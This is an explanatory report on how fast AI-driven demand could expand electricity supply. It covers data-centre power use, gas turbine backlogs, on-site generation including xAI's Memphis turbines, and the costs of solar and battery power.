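# Whether advanced AI could rapidly expand its own electricity supply

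## The loop from electricity to AI and back

The chips that train and run AI models sit in data centres, large buildings full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. A data centre can run only as many chips as its power supply allows, and power plants and power lines usually take years to build. Some researchers think that capable AI could shorten that time by doing or directing much of the work of designing, making and installing power equipment. The added electricity would run more AI, which would help to build more power plants.

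How quickly AI could expand its electricity supply matters for forecasts of AI itself. If electricity limits how many chips can run, AI can still improve through algorithms that get more out of the same chips, but the number of running chips can grow no faster than the power supply. Anyone who expects a hundredfold increase in AI hardware within a few years therefore has to explain where the electricity will come from.

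### Once round the loop

A power plant sends electricity to a data centre over the public grid or a private line. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *AI energy use* that about 40% of it reaches the AI chips; the rest goes to other server parts, networking, cooling and power conversion. With the same software, powering twice as many chips allows about twice as many copies of an AI model to run, which provides about twice as much AI labour. That labour can go into engineering design, permit applications, factory scheduling or robot control. If it speeds up construction, new power plants start up sooner and supply more electricity for the next round.

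The loop's speed depends on how long each link takes and on how much extra electricity a given amount of extra AI labour brings. The links currently take very different amounts of time. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, plots the waits for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines on a scale that runs to six years.

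The link from AI labour back to construction is also weak so far. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that a lack of digital skills was the largest single barrier to using AI in the IEA's survey of energy companies. If doubling AI labour speeds up construction by only a few percent, each round of the loop adds less than the one before, and the loop fades out.

### Power and energy

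Power is the rate at which electricity flows, and energy is the total that flows over some period. The power of plants and large data centres is usually given in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a 1 GW data centre draws enough power for around a million American homes. National statistics are given in terawatt-hours (TWh), a unit of energy equal to a trillion watt-hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so a steady draw of 1 GW over a year is 8.76 TWh.

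Power plants do not always run at full output. A plant's capacity factor is its average output divided by its maximum output. A 1 GW plant yields 7.9 TWh a year at a capacity factor of 90%, but only 2.2 TWh at 25%. Announcements of new gigawatts can therefore be misleading. At a capacity factor of 25%, it takes 4 GW of capacity to generate as much electricity over a year as a 1 GW data centre uses at full load, and that electricity may not be available when the data centre needs it.

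### How much electricity AI uses now

AI still uses a small share of the world's electricity. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) uses IEA estimates that data centres consumed 485 TWh in 2025, including 155 TWh at AI-focused ones. The world generated 31,800 TWh, so all data centres took 1.5% and AI took 0.5%. The shares are higher in the United States, at 5% for all data centres and probably about 2% for AI. In Virginia, data centres take more than a quarter of the state's electricity.

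| | Use in 2025 (TWh) | The same as average power (GW) | Increase during 2025 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres | 155 | 18 | about 50 |
| All data centres | 485 | 55 | 70 |
| United States | about 4,200 | about 480 | about 80 |
| China | over 9,500 | about 1,080 | about 460 |
| World | 28,600 | about 3,260 | about 800 |

The increases come from growth rates and totals in the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* and the agency's estimate that AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. The American total is approximate. According to Our World in Data, the European Union consumes 6,200 kilowatt-hours per person per year and the United States about twice that, which comes to roughly 4,200 TWh for 340 million Americans. The world figure, from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets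 navigate energy price shocks*, is for consumption, which is lower than generation because power plants use some of their own output and power lines lose some.

China's electricity consumption grew in one year by about three times what all AI-focused data centres used. In the United States, total demand rose by only 2%, and data centres accounted for around half of that increase. A country that already adds hundreds of terawatt-hours a year can power a great deal of new AI by diverting part of its normal growth. The United States, which probably accounts for more than half of AI's current electricity use, has much less normal growth to divert.

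Estimates of AI's own electricity use differ, mostly because they measure different things. Epoch AI calculates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW. It multiplies the number of chips of each type by their maximum rated draw, then by 2.5 to cover cooling, networking and everything else in the building. This is an upper limit that assumes every chip runs at full power at once, whereas the IEA's 155 TWh is the total used over a year, which averages about 18 GW. The two figures are compatible, since chips rarely run at their maximum and many of those sold late in 2025 ran for only a small part of the year. The consultancy Gartner estimates that AI servers alone, without the rest of the site, used roughly 20% of data centre power in 2025 and will use 31% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*.

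The forecasts differ more widely. The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, with the AI-focused part tripling, and in November 2026 it still warned that demand could double by 2030, according to *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026). Tripling from 18 GW would bring the AI-focused part to an average of a little over 50 GW worldwide. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) extrapolates the recent trend to 100 GW for AI data centres in the United States alone, not far below the 120 GW that all of American industry averaged in 2025.

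Ostrovsky also reports that the power requirements of data centres have roughly doubled every year. Today's supply could not sustain that pace for long. Starting from 30 GW at the end of 2025, AI capacity would grow by 30 GW in the first year, 60 GW in the second and 120 GW in the third. According to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, the IEA forecasts that world demand will grow by about 1,100 TWh a year up to 2030, equivalent to an average of 126 GW. In 2028, AI alone would therefore need about as much new power as the IEA expects for the whole world, including AI (somewhat less if the chips run below their rating).

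Analysts disagree about whether electricity is already the main constraint. Ostrovsky thinks American supply will probably keep up, because energy costs little compared with the chips it powers and AI companies can afford to pay for speed. For example, xAI used gas turbines to help bring a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days. The IEA is more cautious. It thinks shortages of grid connections and turbines, as well as memory chips, have made the more aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. Both can be right, because a rich buyer can outbid others for existing turbines, but meeting higher demand from every buyer requires manufacturing more of them.

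### Software feedback and hardware feedback

If AI takes over more of the work of improving AI, progress could feed on itself in several ways, not all of which need new power plants. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the Oxford research institute Forethought, separates three feedback loops: AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and help produce more chips. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a rapid rise of AI capabilities to well past human performance. It could come from software alone, from software and chip design together, or from all three loops at once, which the paper calls a "full-stack" explosion.

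In software feedback, AI improves AI algorithms while the stock of chips and power stays fixed. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, this loop sustains itself if doubling the research effort makes the algorithms at least twice as good. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality, who can double the quality of the algorithms again. Otherwise, progress slows with each round. Estimates from past research are consistent with either outcome, though 80,000 Hours sees a good chance that the returns are high enough.

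Even then, software progress without additional computing hardware is large but bounded in the model presented in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025). A cap on electricity may make that progress end sooner. Ostrovsky notes that AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on their final training runs. AI researchers with plenty of ideas but no new chips would therefore have to wait for machines to test them on.

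Hardware feedback occurs when AI increases the supply of the chips, data centres and power it runs on. This includes better chip design, which is only loosely tied to electricity because a more efficient chip does more computing with the same power. According to Epoch AI's records, the computing capacity of the largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months, and its power capacity every ten. Computing has therefore grown about 3.3 times a year and power 2.3 times, so computing per watt has risen roughly 40% a year. Epoch AI's separate figure for efficiency gains in AI hardware is also about 40% a year. At that rate, replacing old chips with new ones could double computing in about two years without any new power. Each additional chip of a given type, however, needs its full share of new power.

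Physical production is likely to start growing later than AI software, and Davidson and Hadshar, in *The industrial explosion* (2025), also expect it to grow more slowly. Software research happens on computers, where AI is already strong, and a better program can be copied to every data centre almost at once. Factories and power plants require manual work, most of which people will have to do at first because there are few capable robots. Each new machine takes materials and time to make, move and install.

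Davidson and colleagues think the hardware loops could accelerate to very fast rates even if they start slowly and software progress stalls early. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software. One reason is that a second factory, given the same inputs, makes as much as the first, whereas research usually gets harder once the easy ideas have been found. The argument weakens if some input, such as land or copper, cannot be doubled along with the rest.

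### Three ways AI could speed up building

AI could direct human workers, for example by guiding an inexperienced electrician through a difficult job or planning a site so that crews and parts arrive in the right order. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Their estimate multiplies three rough guesses. Individual workers become about twice as productive, better-run organisations triple output, and twice as many people do manual work. The product is twelve, which they round to ten. They say they are uncertain about the size of the gains, and an error in any one factor changes the total by the same proportion.

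AI could also replace the workers with robots. This would remove the limit set by the number of people, because robots can help build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar argue that if AI did all the mental work, a system of robots and factories using current physical technology could copy itself about once a year.

AI could also invent better technology, such as a cheaper solar panel or a reactor that crews can assemble in months, so that each gigawatt takes less labour, material or time. Davidson and Hadshar's last stage, nanotechnology, is much more distant. Very small machines would build structures to order within the limits of physics. Their evidence for this stage is less direct than for the other two.

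### How fast is "rapidly"?

Doubling time is a convenient measure of growth. At a steady continuous growth rate *g*, it equals 0.693 divided by *g*. The IEA forecasts that world electricity demand will grow 3.6% in 2026, a rate that would double demand in about 19 years. China's 2025 growth rate of 5.1% would double its demand in about 14 years. Even a doubling in five years would be much faster than either.

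The claims in the literature fall into three ranges. If AI-directed workers raised the yearly addition of electricity tenfold, from 800 to 8,000 TWh, the world would double its current consumption in about three and a half years. Davidson and Hadshar expect robot factories to double about once a year, and Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses data on American industry to estimate a similar rate for a fully automated economy. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling every week and the natural resource limits that might prevent it. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, which would take ten years at the yearly pace and ten weeks at the weekly one. A fixed addition of 8,000 TWh a year does not compound, so the second doubling would take about seven years and the third about fourteen.

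*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine arguments against explosive growth and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. It still concludes that high confidence in such growth is unwarranted, partly because physical bottlenecks and the strength of regulation remain open questions.

Those bottlenecks constrain growth most through construction time. Suppose that electricity supply is to double every year and that a plant takes three years to build. Plants begun this year would start up during the fourth year, when supply has to grow from eight to sixteen times today's level. Builders would therefore have to start eight times today's world capacity this year. If a plant took three months to build, they would have to start only about 1.2 times today's capacity.

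## Gas turbines and on-site generation

Many American data centre developers want gas-fired plants, which can run day and night. Most of the delay between committing money to such a plant and getting its first electricity is now spent waiting for the turbine. In a gas turbine, a compressor forces air into a combustion chamber, where burning fuel heats it. The hot gas spins rows of blades that drive the compressor and an electric generator. A simple-cycle plant has only this machine and turns roughly 35–40% of the fuel's energy into electricity. A combined-cycle plant also uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine, which raises efficiency to about 60%.

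### From order to first power

A developer needs a site, a gas pipeline connection and an air-pollution permit. It usually pays a turbine maker to reserve a manufacturing slot, then later converts the reservation into a firm order. At the German maker Siemens Energy, this conversion takes six to twelve months on average, according to S&P Global. The maker buys castings and forgings from suppliers, machines them, and assembles and tests the turbine. Meanwhile, contractors lay foundations and install the pipework and electrical equipment.

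Building a simple-cycle plant takes about a year. A combined-cycle plant takes two to three years, because the boiler, steam turbine and cooling system need far more welding and piping. Some developers run the gas turbines first and add the steam section later, so they get part of the power early.

Site work and turbine manufacturing can overlap, so the start date depends on whichever takes longer. In August 2026, Siemens Energy's lead time from order to delivery was three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). The American maker GE Vernova was already taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). If AI halved the time a crew needs to install a turbine, a buyer reserving a 2031 slot would save a few months out of about five years.

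### Blades and vanes

The hardest parts to make are the blades and vanes just behind the combustion chamber. The blades spin with the shaft, and the fixed vanes between them steer the gas. In the most advanced turbines, the gas arrives at around 1,600°C, above the melting point of the nickel alloys in these parts. Cooler air from the compressor flows through narrow channels inside each part and out through small holes, and a ceramic coating keeps out some of the heat.

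To cast a hollow blade, workers mould wax around a ceramic core shaped like the cooling channels. They coat the wax with more ceramic, melt the wax out, and pour molten alloy into the gap in a vacuum furnace. For blades in the hottest parts of the turbine, they draw the mould out of the furnace at a few millimetres a minute, so that the metal's crystals line up along the blade or the whole blade forms a single crystal. They do this because boundaries between crystals are weak points at high temperature. A chemical bath then dissolves the core, and workers heat-treat, machine, drill, coat and inspect the blade. Inspectors reject blades with serious flaws, because a blade that breaks at full speed can wreck the turbine.

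Few foundries can cast gas turbine blades in volume. Two American companies, Precision Castparts and Howmet Aerospace, are among the largest. They also cast blades for jet engines, so turbine makers compete with aircraft-engine makers for the same furnaces. Turbines already in service need new blades every few years, so each turbine sold adds to later demand for castings. A turbine maker can bring in another foundry, but it has to test the new parts for long periods at operating temperature before installing them in a customer's machine.

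### How many years of production the makers have sold

The three global makers of large gas turbines are GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Japan's Mitsubishi, according to Bloomberg Government's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026). In January 2026 GE Vernova had no free slots before 2029, although it had raised production several times in the previous sixteen months.

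GE Vernova's gas turbine orders and reservations more than doubled in a year. They rose from 55 GW in mid-2025 (GE Vernova, 2025) to 83 GW at the end of that year (GE Vernova's annual results), 100 GW at the end of March 2026 (Industrial Info Resources) and 116 GW at the end of June (Martucci). The company shipped 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026 (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2026), so customers must have signed up for about 19 GW in that quarter.

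The 116 GW consists of 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of reservations, so it is hard to compare with Siemens Energy's 69 GW, which excludes reservations. Siemens Energy had more firm orders in the summer, despite the smaller headline number. S&P Global reports that the company expected 90–100 GW of orders and reservations combined by the end of September. Penrod (2026), in *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*, reports that Mitsubishi had a backlog of 35 GW of large turbines. The three headline figures, which Jaffe (2026) lists together in *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*, add up to 220 GW.

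Dividing each backlog by yearly output gives the years of production it represents:

| | Backlog (GW) | Output (GW a year) | Years of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova, firm orders | 53 | 20 | 2.7 |
| GE Vernova, orders and reservations | 116 | 20 | 5.8 |
| Siemens Energy, firm orders | 69 | 24 | 2.9 |
| Siemens Energy, expected orders and reservations | 90–100 | 24 | 3.8–4.2 |

GE Vernova's 20 GW is the yearly pace the company expected to reach in the third quarter of 2026. At the pace of its April–June shipments, the full backlog would take almost ten years to ship. Siemens Energy's 24 GW is four times the 6 GW it shipped in the same quarter, which may not have been typical.

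GE Vernova's planned expansion shortens the wait a little. Turbomachinery Magazine reports targets of 24 GW a year for 2028 and 30 GW for 2030. If output rises steadily between those years, GE Vernova will finish the 116 GW in early 2031, which fits the delivery dates it was offering.

The autumn results of the two largest makers differ. GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors on 28 October that orders and reservations for gas turbines had slowed, according to *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* (Martucci, 2026). *GE Vernova Beats, Raises Guidance and Buys Trench Group* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the company's total orders still roughly doubled from a year earlier to $29.3 billion, but that total includes grid equipment and services. Demand for turbines may have weakened, or fewer buyers may want one they cannot get until 2031.

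Siemens Energy executives said in November that high turbine demand could last through 2035, according to *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (Penrod, 2026). The company's backlog for all products had reached €164 billion.

### Why the makers expand slowly

Turbine makers have built factories for a boom before. Around 2000, American power companies rushed to order gas plants, and in 2002 they brought 57 GW of gas capacity into service, according to the US Energy Information Administration. The country then had more plants than it needed, gas prices rose, and lenders pulled back after the energy trader Enron collapsed. Several companies that had built the plants, including Mirant, NRG and Calpine, went bankrupt between 2003 and 2005. Turbine orders fell steeply.

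A second slump followed in the 2010s. In November 2017 Siemens, whose energy business later became Siemens Energy, estimated that the world's factories could make about 400 large gas turbines a year and that demand would settle at around 110. It announced about 6,900 job cuts, most of them in its power divisions. A month later General Electric, GE Vernova's former parent, announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business.

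Turbine makers are expanding again, though much more slowly than AI companies are adding chips. GE Vernova's targets amount to 50% growth in four years, a doubling time of almost seven years. Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity, and the Italian maker Ansaldo Energia is returning to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*).

If AI's power capacity kept doubling every year, it would need another 30 GW in the first year and 60 GW in the second. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together currently make about 44 GW of gas turbines a year for all customers. Selling all of them to AI data centres would cover the first year's growth but not the second's.

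Cheap AI labour could make it less risky for manufacturers to build new production lines, but it would not remove the risk. Suppose, using invented figures, that a line costs $1 billion, takes three years to build and then earns $250 million a year. It needs four years of full sales to recover its cost, so demand has to hold up for seven years from the decision to build. If AI engineers cut the cost by a fifth and the building time to two years, the line breaks even after a little over five years. The manufacturer would still lose money if the boom ended in the fourth year.

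Customers could take on more of that risk by paying for the factory themselves or committing to buy turbines for many years. An AI company that expected its need for power to double every year would have good reason to do so. The makers' current plans suggest that they don't expect demand to grow nearly that fast, or that nobody has offered them enough money to build for such growth. S&P Global quotes a Siemens Energy executive calling the market "supply-constrained rather than demand-constrained" even after the expansions. *Gasturbinen-Boom bei Siemens Energy* (2026), a German market report, puts new turbine orders at 38 GW in three months, 71% more than a year earlier. GE Vernova and Siemens Energy together shipped 9 GW from April to June.

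### Smaller machines that arrive sooner

Developers who cannot wait for a large turbine or a grid connection are buying smaller generators, which they install beside the data centre and connect to it directly. The industry calls this on-site or "behind-the-meter" generation.

Aeroderivative turbines are adapted jet engines that produce about 30–50 megawatts (MW) each, a tenth or less of the output of the largest turbines. They leave the factory as nearly complete modules and can start within minutes. GE Vernova sold 61 of them and 52 heavy-duty turbines in the second quarter of 2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine. The American company ProEnergy converts used Boeing 747 engines into such turbines. In December 2025 Boom Supersonic, a start-up developing an airliner, announced a 1.21 GW order from the data centre builder Crusoe for a turbine based on its engine design, with deliveries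 to begin in 2027. AI engineering could probably help new suppliers such as Boom most, because they have to design and test a machine before they can sell it, although they still need cast blades.

Companies such as Baker Hughes and Caterpillar's subsidiary Solar Turbines make small industrial turbines, which mostly produce 5–40 MW. Baker Hughes won a 1.1 GW power generation order for an American technology company's data centres, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Baker Hughes beats estimates for the eleventh straight quarter* (2026).

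Piston engines work like very large lorry engines and produce up to about 20 MW each. They need no turbine blades in their main power section and convert 40–50% of the fuel's energy into electricity, more than most small turbines, but their many moving parts need frequent maintenance. Caterpillar is expanding production of engines and turbines for data centres (Owens, *Caterpillar expands production of engines and turbines to meet data center demand*, 2026). Its order backlog for all products was $78 billion in the third quarter, almost double that of a year earlier, so the shortage is spreading to substitutes too.

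Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it. They emit very little of the nitrogen oxides that cause smog, which makes permits easier to get. The main supplier, Bloom Energy, said in October 2025 that it had delivered fuel cells to an Oracle data centre in 55 days. It planned to have the capacity to make 2 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026, a tenth of GE Vernova's turbine output. The cells cost more to buy than most engines or turbines, and operators have to replace the working parts after about five years.

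### xAI in Memphis

Elon Musk's AI company xAI used such machines to get a data centre running quickly. It announced the 140 MW Memphis site, Colossus, in June 2024, and in early September Musk said that 100,000 Nvidia chips were running there. The site took 122 days to bring into operation. xAI saved time by moving into an empty appliance factory instead of putting up a new building.

The local grid could supply only about 50 MW at first. xAI supplied the rest with gas turbines on trailers, mostly rented, and had more than a dozen on site by that summer. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the regional power supplier, approved 150 MW of grid power in November 2024, and a new substation to deliver it began operating in May 2025. The turbines therefore gave xAI additional power most of a year before the grid did.

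By then the site had many more of them. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, counted 35 turbines, with a combined capacity of about 420 MW, in aerial photographs taken in spring 2025. None had an air-pollution permit. Local officials held that turbines on site for less than 364 days did not need one. The law centre argued that the Clean Air Act required a permit for a pollution source that large, and estimated that the turbines could emit 1,200–2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The site is near mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had poor air quality. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it intended to sue.

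xAI had applied in January 2025 for a permit covering 15 turbines with a capacity of 247 MW. The county health department granted it on 2 July, with a limit of 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which requires pollution controls that many of the earlier turbines lacked. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency rejected the argument that turbines like these could avoid permits by counting as temporary, mobile engines.

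Other developers can copy only part of xAI's approach, because xAI rented turbines from a limited stock and ran them for about a year before it had a permit. AI played no visible part in the speed. xAI was willing to pay a high price and accept legal risk, which other companies can choose to do with or without better AI.

### What on-site power costs

Small generators burn more fuel per megawatt-hour than a large combined-cycle plant. At an assumed gas price of $4 per million British thermal units, fuel costs about $23 per megawatt-hour in a combined-cycle plant with an efficiency of 60%, compared with $34 in a small generator at 40% and $39 at 35%. For a 1 GW data centre running at full load, using the small generators would add $100–140 million a year to the fuel bill.

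The extra fuel costs little compared with leaving chips idle. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a 1 GW AI data centre costs $50–60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. If the Nvidia equipment loses its value evenly over five years, each month of delay wastes almost $600 million. Starting one month earlier would therefore save enough to pay for four to six years of extra fuel.

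On-site plants also need spare machines, since they may have no grid to fall back on. Smaller units reduce the spare capacity required. A 1 GW site needs 1.5 GW of equipment if it runs two 500 MW turbines with a third in reserve, but only 1.1 GW if it runs fifty 20 MW machines with five in reserve. Large plants have also become more expensive to build. John Ketchum, the chief executive of the power company NextEra Energy, said in 2025 that a combined-cycle plant cost $2,400 per kilowatt, up from $785 in 2022. At that price, a 1 GW plant costs $2.4 billion, less than a tenth of the cost of the chips it would power.

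In early 2026, the research firm Cleanview counted 46 planned American data centres that intended to generate their own power. Their combined capacity was 56 GW, about 30% of all planned US data centre capacity. The count comes from developers' own plans, and many of the projects may never get built. In a 2025 survey by Bloom Energy, the industry expected 27% of data centres to run entirely on on-site power by 2030, up from 1% in 2024. Bloom sells on-site power equipment, so its forecast may be too high. Supplying all 56 GW in Cleanview's count with gas turbines would take more than a year of GE Vernova's and Siemens Energy's entire current output, and other customers have already ordered most of that output.

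## Solar panels and batteries

Solar panels don't need cast turbine blades, and dozens of manufacturers compete to sell them. Panels come in identical units of roughly 600 watts, so a manufacturer can expand by installing more copies of the same production line. At the site, crews drive steel posts into the ground, bolt panels to them and connect the cables. The first rows can generate power while work continues on the others, and nobody has to bring in fuel. For these reasons, people who expect electricity supply to double every year or two are usually thinking of solar. However, a data centre needs power all night and all winter, and a battery sized for one night stores too little to help much during a cloudy week.

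### From quartz to a working array

Manufacturers heat quartz with carbon in an electric furnace to get silicon that is about 99% pure. Chemical plants purify it further into polysilicon, a step that uses much of the energy needed to make a panel. Ingot makers melt the polysilicon, draw out one large crystal and saw it into wafers thinner than a fifth of a millimetre. Cell factories treat the wafers so that sunlight drives a current through them, and print silver contacts on them to collect it. Module factories then wire the cells together and seal them behind glass.

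All of these stages have spare capacity. The IEA expected the world's factories to be able to make more than 1,100 GW of panels a year by the end of 2024. Polysilicon plants can produce about three million tonnes a year, enough for some 1,400 GW at 2.1 grams per watt. Customers installed 664 GW in 2025, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). Some of the idle lines are obsolete, but the industry's nominal capacity would allow it to raise output by two thirds without building new factories.

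The glut has hurt manufacturers. IEA PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026) reports that Chinese panel prices had fallen more than 60% from their 2023 level and that manufacturers' losses had reached almost $5 billion. Large polysilicon producers have discussed buying up and closing about a third of their industry's capacity, so the spare factories may close before AI companies need them.

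Building a solar farm takes longer than buying the panels, but less time than waiting for a large gas turbine. *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch* (North American Clean Energy, 2025), an article by researchers who modelled off-grid solar for data centres, estimates 12–18 months from concept to operation. This estimate assumes quick approvals and work on several parts of the project at once.

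### China's build-out

World solar capacity passed 3,000 GW in early 2026, having tripled in four years, according to pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW 2025*. It therefore doubled every 2.5 years. China installed 382 GW of the 664 GW added worldwide in 2025. TaiyangNews' *CPIA*, citing China's solar industry association, reports that China had 1,200 GW at the end of that year and had installed about 80% of it in 2021–2025. The Chinese total therefore grew fivefold in five years, doubling about every 26 months. No other country has added generating capacity of any kind so fast. In May 2025 alone, China connected 93 GW, more than twice what the United States installed in the whole year.

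A gigawatt of solar panels generates less electricity on average than a gigawatt of gas plants. PVTIME's *Global PV Additions Set for First Two-Decade Fall in 2026* puts solar output in 2025 at 2,778 TWh, which implies an average capacity factor of about 12%. The figure is this low because many panels sit on roofs or in cloudy places. At that rate, the panels installed in 2025 will supply an average of 80 GW, more than four times what AI-focused data centres used that year.

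Several conditions made the Chinese pace possible. Developers bought from domestic factories, and every stage of production was available in China. State banks lent cheaply to state-owned power companies that had government targets to meet. Local governments provided desert land, and households and businesses put panels on their roofs with few approvals. Electricity demand was growing by hundreds of terawatt-hours a year. Until mid-2025, grid companies bought much of the solar power at fixed prices, so developers did not have to worry about low prices at noon on sunny days.

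The boom ended when that last condition changed. In June 2025 China moved new solar plants to market prices, which caused a rush to finish projects beforehand and a sharp slowdown afterwards (BB.LV, *The World Loses Interest in Solar Panels*, 2025). China added 110.83 GW in the first nine months of 2026, 54% less than a year earlier (*Chinas Photovoltaik-Zubau sinkt in den ersten drei Quartalen 2026 um 54 Prozent*, 2026). Its total solar capacity was 1,330 GW at the end of October, up 16.3% in a year (*Chinese PV Industry Brief*, 2026), which lengthens the doubling time to 4.6 years.

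In June 2026 the trade association SolarPower Europe forecast world installations of 612 GW for the year, the first fall in over two decades. It expected China to install only 24% less than in 2025, so the real total may be lower. The energy research firm BloombergNEF attributes the slowdown to policy changes and saturated markets (Energy Connects, *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says*, 2025). Factory output is not currently limiting solar, so panels would be available to a large new customer able to use the power.

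### The learning curve

Solar panels have become cheaper as the world has made more of them. Economists describe this with a learning rate *L*, the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. After *n* doublings, a product that originally cost *C* costs *C* × (1 − *L*)ⁿ.

Estimates of *L* for solar vary widely. Our World in Data puts the long-run rate for panels at about 20%. Casey Handmer, a physicist whose company Terraform Industries makes synthetic fuel with solar power, gave a rate of 30–40% in his 2023 essay *Radical Energy Abundance* and 43% in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *China is killing the US on energy*.

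If panels cost 10 cents per watt at today's total of 3,000 GW, three more doublings, to 24,000 GW, would lower the price to 5.1 cents at a learning rate of 20%, or to 1.9 cents at 43%. Those doublings would take seven and a half years at the growth rate of 2021–2025, or 34 years if installations stayed at 612 GW a year.

The recent price collapse is poor evidence for the higher rate. World capacity grew by only about 70% between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, less than one doubling, while Chinese prices fell by more than 60%. Much of that fall comes from manufacturers selling at a loss, and prices could rise again if enough of them close.

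Panels are now a small part of the cost of an American solar farm. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) assumes that a solar farm in West Texas costs $1.12 per watt. Free panels would cut that by less than a tenth, because most of the money goes on steel, labour, electrical equipment, financing and tariffs. Handmer thinks these costs will fall too. His essay predicts that complete solar arrays will cost 3 cents per watt within 15 years, about a fortieth of S&P Global's figure, without any breakthroughs.

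### A steady gigawatt from sunlight

Suppose a 1 GW data centre in Texas has neither a grid connection nor a gas pipeline. Handmer puts the capacity factor of solar panels there at about 25%, so 4 GW of them would generate enough energy over a year. However, most of that energy has to pass through a battery, and S&P Global assumes a 20% loss, which raises the requirement to 5 GW.

The battery has to last through a winter night, which is roughly 15 hours long at middle latitudes, according to Carbon Brief's *How solar panels and batteries can now run close to 24/365*. The site therefore needs 15 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of storage, plus a margin. Most solar farms with batteries have far less. The Gemini project near Las Vegas, for example, can deliver 380 MW from its batteries for four hours, which is enough to sell solar power in the evening but far too little to run a data centre until morning.

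*Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025), by the energy think tank Ember, uses real weather data to model 6 GW of panels with 17 GWh of batteries. It finds that they would supply 97% of the electricity needed for a constant 1 GW in Las Vegas and 99% in Muscat, but only 62% in Birmingham. The state-owned company Masdar is building a plant of about this size in Abu Dhabi. Construction began in October 2025, and Masdar expects the plant to start operating in 2027, according to Energy-Storage.News' *Masdar reaches financial close on ‘round-the-clock’ hybrid solar project*. Handmer specifies much more equipment because he wants power 99.99% of the time, or all but 53 minutes a year.

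The table scales each design to 1 GW and prices it using S&P Global's figures for Texas, which include about $210 per kilowatt-hour of storage.

| Design | Panels (GW) | Storage (GWh) | Cost in Texas ($ billion) | Expected supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global, West Texas | 4.3 | 14 | 7.9 | Falls short in dull spells of several days |
| Masdar, Abu Dhabi | 5.2 | 19 | 9.8 | "Baseload", according to Masdar |
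| Ember, Las Vegas | 6 | 17 | 10.3 | 97% |
| Handmer, Texas | 10 | 24 | 16.2 | 99.99% |

Masdar is paying $6.1 billion, much less than the same equipment would cost in Texas. Even Handmer's version would add only about 30% to the $50–60 billion cost of a 1 GW data centre. Gas is still much cheaper. S&P Global calculates that electricity costs $130 per megawatt-hour from its solar design and $61 from a combined-cycle gas plant, before tax credits.

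Handmer's estimate of the land looks too low. He allows one acre (0.4 hectares) per megawatt of panels, or 10,000 acres for the 1 GW site. Panels that turn 25% of full sunlight into electricity produce about a megawatt per acre only if they cover the ground completely. Real solar farms leave gaps for access and to prevent rows from shading one another. DNV's *Find out what it takes to design, build, and operate* describes Gemini as having panels with a combined rating of about 970 MW on a little under 5,000 acres, which is about five acres per megawatt. At that density, Handmer's site would cover about 50,000 acres, or 200 square kilometres. The American desert has room for many such sites (a hundred would take up about 7% of Nevada), but finding and buying that much land around one data centre is harder than his figure suggests.

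### Handmer's case, and the last few percent

Handmer accepts that gas is the sensible choice for a company that wants one large data centre soon and can still get turbines. He expects this approach to stop working as the industry grows, because a supply chain that can serve 1 GW of new data centres a year may not be able to serve 50 or 100. A bank that finances a turbine factory also has to believe that the turbines will still sell in twenty years, against solar panels and batteries that keep getting cheaper. Like Ostrovsky, he thinks AI companies can afford to pay a lot for power. An off-grid site on private land needs an optical fibre for data but no power line.

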